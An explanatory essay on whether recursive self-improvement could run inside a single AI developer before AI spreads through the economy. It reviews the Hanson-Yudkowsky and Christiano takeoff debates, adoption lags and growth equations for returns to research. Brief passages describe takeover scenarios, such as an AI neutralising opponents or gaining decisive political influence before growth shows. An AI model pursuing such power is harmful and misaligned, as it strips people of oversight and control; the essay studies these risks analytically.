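# Recursive self-improvement inside a single AI developer, and whether it requires broad deployment first

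## What is being claimed, and what would count as broad deployment?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do research that makes their successors better at AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of it in 1965, but for most of the field's history people carried out every step of AI research themselves. At the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. If this went far enough, progress could speed up sharply inside a single company. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which years of advances arrive within months. People disagree about whether AI would first have to spread through the rest of the economy, into places such as offices,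 shops and hospitals.

### How a developer makes a better model

A large language model is a program with billions of numerical settings. A training run adjusts those settings by processing huge amounts of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips. Most of the work of improving a model comes before that run. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses its own models, much of AI research aims at adding one improvement to a core model. Researchers think of a change, such as a different way of learning from errors or a new set of practice problems. They write tests of whether it helps, build the software to try it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and include the changes that work in a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

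AI agents, which are models that write and run code and work through a task over many steps, now work alongside the developer's staff. When a new model is ready, the developer uses it for its own research, often before any customer has access. This is called internal deployment, and it creates a loop in which each model can help develop the next.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs as research labour, experiment compute, training compute and data. Research labour comes from people and from AI agents, which need chips to run. Experiment compute is the chip time used to test ideas, and training compute is the chip time used for the large run that produces the model. Data includes text, code and the practice environments in which a model attempts a problem and receives feedback on whether it succeeded.

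AI developers spend more on experiments than on the final training runs for the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took roughly 23% and 12% of the spending. Chips tend to sit idle for longer during experiments, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the computation than of the spending. Even so, a developer that wants faster research needs many chips for experiments.

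Better chips and better ideas both raise a model's ability, and researchers put the two on one scale with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = A × T

Here T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the same level with a third of the calculation, A triples, and a training run on the same chips has three times the effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues say the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. They also cite estimates that A triples each year and that T has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Together, those rates would increase effective compute (A × T) twelve- to fifteenfold a year.

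Only the growth in A could continue on a fixed stock of chips. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms, data and training methods make A grow faster and faster while the number of chips stays roughly the same. This form of recursive self-improvement is the most likely to stay inside one company, because a developer can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build.

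The formula treats A and T as interchangeable, which assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. But Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past algorithmic progress had mostly favoured large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a model in which ability equals min(A, T) × T. Once A overtakes T in that model, further algorithmic improvements add nothing until the developer obtains more chips. Effective compute therefore summarises past progress reasonably well, but it is a less reliable guide to what research would yield if the supply of chips stopped growing.

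### Degrees of recursive self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion because writers use it in different senses. A research note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found some writers applying it to any feedback from one model's abilities to the next model, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, and others only to research that runs without people. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, recalls an older and narrower sense from 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the term for a system rewriting the algorithm it was running on. Today's models have no special insight into their own workings, and the current use of the term does not require any. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the "self" refers only to the structure of the process. A model that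 writes the training code for its successor is taking part in the loop, much as a human engineer would.

Some useful AI work does not lead to recursive self-improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes between improving the products of research and improving the research process. An agent that makes a training program run twice as fast has improved a product. If the resulting model is no better at research than the last one, the next improvement will take as much effort as before, or more, because the easy ideas have already been used.

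AI research automation means AI doing tasks that the developer's human researchers and engineers used to do, and it comes in degrees. At the low end, a person directs the work and AI helps with single steps. Further along, AI does most of the tasks while people choose the goals and check the results. At the far end, AI runs the whole cycle, including choosing what to investigate.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, divides this range into five levels. At level 4, AI plans, carries out and revises work within objectives people set, and at level 5 it also forms the objectives. Nine of the project's main contributors rated eleven kinds of task, and their ratings ranged from level 2 to level 4, so a single grade for a whole laboratory would hide that variation.

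The developers' milestones fall at different points on the range. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher, which would still work under human supervision. People at the company continue to set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says the company has not reached that point. By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, according to figures cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues.

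Another way to place a laboratory on the range is to imagine removing its human workers. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes three milestones that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed for any sector of work. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could barely keep producing without humans, "parity" when losing the AI would slow work more than losing all the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. An AI developer could be far from adequacy and still get large benefits from its agents.

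*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that, in AI-assisted research in general, evidence for a low degree of automation does not establish a higher one. If writing code takes up a fifth of a research cycle and agents halve that time, the whole cycle becomes only a tenth shorter. Even full automation would not guarantee that progress accelerates, because each further improvement may be harder to find than the last.

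### Three things called deployment

"Deployment" can refer to at least three things. The first is use, meaning that many people have access to AI and use it regularly. The second is broad deployment in the strict sense, meaning that AI does a substantial share of the paid work in many industries. The third is growth, meaning a rise in economic output large enough to show in national statistics.

Use can be universal while the other two are absent. Every employee of an accounting firm might use a chatbot each week to draft emails, saving fifteen minutes in a forty-hour week. A survey would show 100% adoption, but AI would have taken over only about 0.6% of the firm's working time. If every firm in the country adopted chatbots this way over three years and used all the saved time productively, output would rise by about 0.2% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary fluctuation.

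Real surveys show a similar gap. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Output figures also exclude some of AI's value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran experiments asking people how much money they would want to give up chatbots, and found that the benefit to consumers was well above AI firms' revenue.

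Broad deployment can also happen without much economic growth. If insurers, retailers and law firms used AI to do the same work with fewer staff, and the people who left found no other jobs, AI would be doing a large share of paid work while total output barely changed. Heavy use in one sector is not broad deployment, even if software companies hand nearly all their coding to agents and spend heavily on them. A developer's internal deployment does not count toward broad deployment at all.

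Much of the literature on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from significantly useful to far beyond human ability, uses very high economic growth as its test. Among the definitions that Cunningham collects, the economist William Nordhaus sets the threshold at 20% growth a year, and Tom Davidson at 30%. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, asks whether world output will double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within one year. AI could do a great deal of the world's paid work well before growth reached any of these levels, so a forecast that explosive growth will not come first does not rule out broad deployment coming first.

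### Order and need

Two claims are in play when someone predicts that AI will transform the economy before it transforms AI research.

The claim about order is a prediction that wide economic impact will come first. The usual argument is that AI good enough to take over AI research would already be good enough for most other jobs, so those jobs would change sooner. Chan, Winter and colleagues think the opposite is quite possible, partly because AI research is done on computers and has many clear measures of success. The order also depends on the adoption lag, the time between AI being able to do a job and firms using it for that job. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people may keep their research jobs after AI could replace them, because of slow diffusion or regulation, and the same goes for jobs elsewhere. A hospital may take years to reorganise its administration around a new model,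 while the company that made the model can start using it right away. AI could therefore change the AI laboratory before the hospital, even if it could do the hospital's paperwork before it could do AI research.

The claim about need is that the loop cannot run without the money, chips or data that deployment brings. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop requires that greater AI ability lead to better algorithms, but not that it raise economic output. They then add a second route, in which output pays for more chips and data, which raise ability further. "Output" in that version can mean a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue, and they note that the single-company version could drive an acceleration without much effect on the wider economy. So a developer might need paying customers but not broad deployment, if a few rich industries paid enough. For now, investors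 cover much of the developers' spending in any case.

The claim that broad deployment will come first and the claim that it is necessary call for different evidence. If AI did half the work in insurance, law and retail by 2029, and one developer's research sped up sharply a year later, that would fit the claim about order. It would not show whether the developer relied on the income and data from that deployment or could have managed with the chips it already had. If a developer's experiments stalled for lack of chips until subscriptions brought in more money, that would be some evidence of need, at least for money. But it would not show whether a model that can run AI experiments can also settle insurance claims.

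The two claims are related. If the loop cannot run without resources that only broad deployment supplies, then broad deployment must come before any loop that runs. But broad deployment could come first without the loop depending on it. If progress took off inside one company while AI still did little of the world's paid work, both claims would be false.

Governments and the public can count on seeing AI throughout the economy before any runaway progress begins only if such progress requires broad deployment. If broad deployment merely tends to come first, a developer that kept its best models for its own research might break the pattern.

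## How did the dispute over one project versus the whole economy begin?

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a still better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge quotes this condition in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

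The argument does not specify where the explosion would happen or how long each step would take. It starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything, so the machine could do any office job by the time it designed its successor. But only its ability to design machines drives the explosion. A machine that was brilliant at designing AI could start the same process even if it drafted contracts badly, so AI would not have to transform office work before AI research.

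### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about where an intelligence explosion would happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which had sought funding to build its own self-improving AI.

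Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help its own staff make better tools, and it keeps the main improvements to itself, selling at most a few minor patents. It plans to work in private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries, so broad deployment comes last. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He noted that sets of tools often improve one another for a while, but that at most three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

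Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a team that built one. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Having tools years ahead of everyone else's did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson attributed this to the fact that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. This is an early version of the claim that recursive self-improvement needs broad deployment, because a company that keeps its tools private lacks the experience of outside users.

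Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be wide if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if early wins bring the resources for later ones. It narrows if information leaks or competitors share technical standards, because rivals can then copy the leader. It also narrows if the leader depends on suppliers, who share in its gains. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had not produced a single winner, whereas our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other.

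Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. A better mouse saves a programmer time without improving the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking has a better mind to apply to the next improvement. Hanson did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

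*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's main claim that a "fast, local increase in capability", over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, would leave one AI far smarter than anything else around. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very quickly. But he thought that many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve together, and that no single project could make all the improvements itself.

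Much then depended on whether one AI could use another's improvements. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard because AI projects in 2008 used very different designs, and he expected that even two AIs with the same design would store what they had learned in forms unreadable to each other. He argued that an AI would find it much easier to rewrite itself than to sell the change to an AI built differently, so improvements would stay with the AI that made them. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many different designs and then settle on one, after which sharing becomes easier.

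The reviewer thinks Hanson was clearly right on this point. The field has settled on neural networks, mostly transformers. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text, and developers routinely reuse parts of one trained model in another. Yudkowsky did better on some other questions. For example, he thought AI would probably arrive before computer simulations of individual human brains, while Hanson leaned slightly the other way.

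Methods are easy to copy, which weakens Yudkowsky's reason for expecting gains to stay inside one project. The gains might still stay there, because a rival can only copy a method it knows about. A developer that uses its best model only for its own research reveals less than one that sells it, so the gaps between developers depend on secrecy as well as on how similar their systems are.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about hardware. Yudkowsky thought algorithms mattered far more than computing power, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Hanson credited most successes in AI to cheaper hardware, which let researchers apply old methods more vigorously. The reviewer again favours Hanson, because the computing power that developers used for training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, and the increase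 was nearly always key to better results.

If a desktop computer had been enough, a small project could have completed recursive self-improvement without customers, investors or new chips. A project that needs far more computing power has to buy, rent or steal it, which takes time and is easier for outsiders to notice. However, the history does not show that a developer with vast data centres must keep adding to them. Yudkowsky also considered a large organisation building an AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start. He found that case hard to analyse but could not rule it out, and it is much closer to the position of today's frontier developers.

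### Christiano's case that the economy changes first

Ten years later, the argument had moved on to what the world would look like just before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI would already have transformed the economy by then. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Christiano as having taken over the gradualist side from Hanson. Christiano's argument does not depend on AIs trading parts or knowledge with one another, though. It has two main premises:

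- Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a cruder version of something is usually easier to make.
- The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth and military power almost as great as the better AI would bring.

If both are true, radical economic change comes before incredibly intelligent AI. Christiano supports this with an argument about investment. Suppose someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits.

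Christiano made the prediction testable by stating it in doubling times. He expects world output to double in four years before it first doubles in one, and to double in eight years before it first doubles in two. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, and it has never doubled in four. Alexander reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's prediction a 69% chance, about four percentage points lower than before Christiano's 2021 debate with Yudkowsky.

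AI Impacts, a research group, checked whether history followed the same pattern, in which world output doubles over a given period only after doubling over a period four times as long. It found exceptions only in prehistory, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. That record favours Christiano's view, although estimates of output so long ago are very rough, and no earlier technology could do the research needed to improve itself.

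Passing the test would not guarantee much warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is just human output plus AI output. If AI output triples each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. With human output held at 1, the years before it look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
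|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and ordinary growth in human output would take it past double. Christiano's prediction therefore comes true, but growth still looks unremarkable at the end of year 1, three years before the one-year doubling begins. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output. The economy would have grown by about an eighth in the previous four years, not counting ordinary growth, so the prediction would fail.

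Christiano does not dispute the intelligence explosion, but he thinks AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, he describes AI that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. The speed might double again after only another six months, and then again after three.

Christiano, the best-known defender of the view that economic change comes first, also accepts that the explosion could come before it. In a further conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. In this scenario, AI has no physical effect on the economy before it becomes faster than people at AI research and takes over that work. The physical effects arrive essentially after an explosion in software. He called this scenario unlikely but coherent. According to Alexander, Christiano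 gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The early growth that Christiano predicts need not involve broad deployment. He thought it very likely that people would mostly apply AI to further progress in hardware and software. He guessed that the research and manufacturing behind hardware and software would make up 10–20% of output by the time AI took over its own improvement. He also told Yudkowsky that Google, then about 1% of the US economy, and its peers might together reach 10–20%, and that wide adoption therefore need not involve very many people. Much of the growth could come from chip factories, data centres and power plants, while schools and law firms changed far less.

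### How growth could stay ordinary until the end

Yudkowsky agrees that a less capable AI will come before a very powerful one, but disputes that it must have nearly as much effect. He says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of humans' impact. He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average and grows if it leads to 1.001. A small gain in ability could have a very large effect if it crossed a similar threshold.

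Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. He argued that AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they should find early on any simple change that makes a system far more useful. This persuaded Alexander not to put much weight on the chimpanzee comparison.

Events since 2021 have fit Christiano's predictions in at least one field, coding. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and expected AI to greatly speed up coding well before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Frontier developers are now at the kind of intermediate stage he expected, where AI writes most of the code but people still direct the research.

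Christiano's conclusion requires both gradual progress in AI ability and firms that are able and willing to use each new system. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow institutions will often stop them. In their debate, they discussed vaccines, which scientists can already design in a day but companies may wait years for permission to sell, so an AI that designed them in an hour would change little. Similarly, perfect machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to hiring people across borders. Yudkowsky thought that a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when a more advanced AI ended the world. He expected economic growth of about 5% a year until then, with no period of rapid growth first.

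An incomplete technology also has a limited economic effect. Yudkowsky called a car that handles 99% of road situations almost worthless economically, although it could work well in a new city built around such cars. By the same reasoning, an AI that did 99% of a job might save an employer very little if the last 1% still required a person on duty all day.

In the conversation between Christiano and colleagues, Cotra answered that large gains could come from mostly unregulated work that customers never see, such as chip design, software research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. Christiano added solar panels, robots and mining equipment, and doubted that every country would refuse to build them. Yudkowsky agreed that if chip manufacturing used much more AI and had no other bottlenecks, it would be a bigger part of a takeoff than he usually imagined. Regulation is a much stronger reason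 to expect late change in hospitals than in chip factories or software companies. However, several of these lightly regulated industries supply AI research, so they could grow very fast while AI did little in most other workplaces.

Yudkowsky also expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, far more advanced than anything on sale. In one of his scenarios, Google DeepMind uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments. It then has the next version work on improving itself, and gives it ten times as much computing time when the results look exciting. Customers would know only the older products. Christiano doubted that a prototype could leap ahead in an industry that had invested trillions of dollars, because competitors would already have found the easy improvements. His argument gives good reason to doubt that an obscure project could surprise everyone, but less reason to doubt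 that the leading company could improve its models step by step and delay their release.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. His concern is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Certain AI abilities would bring about that point after some delay, and others would speed up economic growth after a delay of their own. The two sets of abilities may arrive at different times, and the delays may differ in length. Suppose all the abilities arrived in 2030, an AI needed one year to gain decisive political influence, and firms needed four years to reorganise around AI. The point of no return would come in 2031 and the faster growth in 2034.

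Kokotajlo lists several ways this could happen. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research off the market. The first very capable systems might be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but one could still be worth a million dollars a day to a political faction. The possibility closest to recursive self-improvement in one company is what he calls a "sonic boom" in research tools. In that scenario, AI speeds up research so much that by the time one system has spread widely enough to raise growth, developers have built a series of better ones, at least one of which has already led to the point of no return.

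He also offers the historical precedent of European powers, which ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although growth in world output accelerated sharply only around 1850. A commenter replied that Europe's growth was already extraordinary by earlier standards. Britain's population, for example, grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% a year over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. His main argument does not depend on it, and he presents that argument as a reason for doubt rather than proof that growth will come second.

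He also describes a case in which Christiano's prediction comes true but gives no useful warning. A government and a technology company build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly, but too expensive to transform the economy. Output then grows gradually as costs fall, and doubles over four years before it doubles in one. People lose control long before the four-year doubling is complete.

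### Takeoff length and adoption lag

How much the economy changes before AI becomes superhuman depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with how long firms take to adopt AI. Suppose AI becomes able to do new jobs at a steady rate during a takeoff that lasts L years. Once it can do a certain kind of job, firms hand that work over to it at a steady rate during the next D years. By the end of the takeoff, the share of this work that firms have handed over is:

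- L ÷ 2D, if the takeoff is shorter than the adoption lag
- 1 − (D ÷ 2L), if the takeoff is longer

| Takeoff (L) | Adoption lag (D) | Share handed over by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years | 10% |
| 2 years | 5 years | 20% |
| 5 years | 5 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 75% |
| 5 years | 1 year | 90% |

In every row, AI's abilities improve smoothly, with a slightly worse AI always coming before a better one, but the share of work that has shifted from people to AI ranges from 10% to 90%. Smooth progress in ability therefore does not imply a large economic effect beforehand.

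Suppose also that full adoption would double output. With a one-year takeoff and a five-year adoption lag, output would be 2.5% above trend after six months and 10% above it at the end of the year. A rise of 10% is large, but most of it would come in the last few months, and official statistics might not show it until the takeoff was over. If firms spent the first year on approvals and trials, output would not rise above trend during the takeoff. With a five-year takeoff and a one-year lag, the rise would be obvious, with output 10% above trend after one year, 50% after three and 90% after five.

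Christiano would reject a fixed adoption lag, because he expects firms to deploy powerful AI faster than they deploy today's systems. If the lag fell steadily from five years to one for every kind of job during a one-year takeoff, firms would have handed over about 3.5% of the work to AI by the middle of the year and about 25% by the end. Faster adoption makes the economic effect much larger without giving people much more time to respond.

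The lag also differs between industries. In a two-year takeoff, an industry that adopts AI within six months would have handed over almost 90% of the relevant work to AI by the end, while one that needs ten years would have handed over 10%. The AI developer has one of the shortest lags, so its research could speed up a great deal while slower industries still held back total output.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the length of the takeoff, though less than their reputations suggest. In the conversation between Christiano and colleagues, Cotra summarised Yudkowsky as open to anything from two hours to two years, and Christiano as thinking two years likely and ruling out two hours. Christiano reasoned that an AI able to reach superintelligence on its own in two years would exist well before one that could do it in two hours. He also expected increasingly useful systems for some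 years before that, which would give firms longer to adopt AI. If the whole period from useful to superhuman AI lasts ten years, his prediction of large economic effects holds even if adoption takes five. If the period lasts only a year or two, the prediction holds only if most industries adopt AI within months. The length of the period depends largely on how much each improvement in AI speeds up finding the next one.

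## When does AI doing AI research make progress speed up?

Each improvement in AI makes the next round of research more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up only if the gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study from the research group Forethought. In the model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

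Suppose the first doubling takes two papers, the second takes six and the third takes 18. The two researchers need three months for the second doubling, and the four researchers who follow need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, and every later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

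### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in the whole economy. With labour as the only input, it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^k

- A is software efficiency, which here means how much research work AI can do per unit of computing power.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
- L is research labour.
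- k measures how much extra labour helps. At k = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they add less than that, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is L^k ÷ A^b. While people do the research, L rises only as fast as developers hire. Once AI does the research, L rises in proportion to A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate A^(k−b). This rises with A if k is larger than b, so progress accelerates when the ratio r = k/b, called the returns to research, is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

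Researchers can measure the same ratio, r, before AI takes over the research. The equation implies that if research labour grows at a steady rate for long enough, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as labour, so r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

Take b = 1 and a first doubling of six months. Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(b−k), which is about 0.76 at r = 1.4 and 1.23 at r = 0.7. In months:

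| Doubling | Length at r = 1.4 | Total time | Length at r = 0.7 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 4.5 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 13.4 |
| 3rd | 3.4 | 14.0 | 9.1 | 22.5 |
| 4th | 2.6 | 16.6 | 11.2 | 33.7 |
| 5th | 2.0 | 18.6 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 181.7 |

At r = 1.4, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in 23 months, and infinitely many more doublings follow in the next month and a half. At r = 0.7, the same thousandfold rise takes 15 years.

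The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If b = 1, an r of 1.4 requires k = 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. That is hard to believe. If k = 0.7 and b = 0.5, r is still 1.4, but each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the whole series of doublings takes almost four years, compared with two years when k = 1.4 and b = 1.

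The equation has no term for customers, income or data from outside the company. If labour were the only scarce input, a developer whose AI could do all its research would not need broad deployment. The equation also leaves out the computing power used in experiments, which may matter as much as labour.

### What ends the run

The infinite result comes from extending the equation beyond any range in which it could describe something real. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite on a particular date. Ord also shows that the result depends on the exact form of the equation. In Jones's version, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. If it instead added a fixed amount, doubling times might run 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months. Growth would still be faster than exponential, but the sum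 of those times has no limit, so efficiency would never become infinite.

An AI also needs time to find an improvement, test it and build it into a successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If a cycle takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 in a year, and 12 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time only if the cycles keep getting shorter without limit. Ord therefore expects a period of accelerating progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the cycle. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes a similar point about Jones's equation, which puts no cap on how much research can happen at once. Even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would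 have to wait for their experiments to finish.

Software efficiency must also have a ceiling, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought tries to estimate how far away that ceiling is. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations over 30 years of learning. Forethought assumes that training the first AI able to automate all AI research would take about 10^28, or ten thousand times as many. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, it guesses that software could improve by a factor of 100 to one million before AI learned as efficiently as people do.

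Human learning also falls short of the best possible. People don't live long enough to take in as much data as their brains could use, they spend much of their time on things irrelevant to their work, and their brains can't use some of the learning methods available to computers. Forethought assigns a range to each such factor. Multiplying these ranges gives another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, which Forethought lowers to 4 to 10 in case it has counted some gains twice. This brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

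Those numbers are far larger than any efficiency gain seen so far. Forethought cites a finding that training efficiency for a model like GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it knows of no gain much larger than that over any period. The ceiling could be much closer than six orders of magnitude away, although it would be a coincidence if it lay just above the level of a human researcher.

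### Estimates of r from past progress

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares how fast five kinds of software improved with how fast the research effort behind them grew.

| Software | Period | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
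| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error, logic solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, and linear programming finds the best plan under given constraints.

Chess has by far the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much each update adds to its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 of these measurements into equivalent savings in computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. That shortcut works only if both have been growing steadily for a long time. A fuller statistical model,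 which also allowed for a jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, lowered the estimate to 0.83.

In the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period, and they measured research input by the number of people publishing on the subject. Logic solvers are the only field whose interval lies entirely above 1, but the evidence there is especially weak. They estimated the rate of improvement by combining another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

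Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarizes the results of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who all worked at that research group. It gives the most weight to chess and concludes that the data are not strong evidence for a software intelligence explosion. The returns look high compared with the US economy as a whole, where the same methods give an r of about 0.25.

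Even with good data, these estimates would not measure quite what matters for the feedback loop. The number of AI researchers in the loop depends on how efficiently a trained model runs, but the vision estimate concerns the computing power needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns the amount of practice a model needs. The chess estimate measures research effort by counting computer tests, so it may reflect the value of extra experiments as much as the value of extra researchers.

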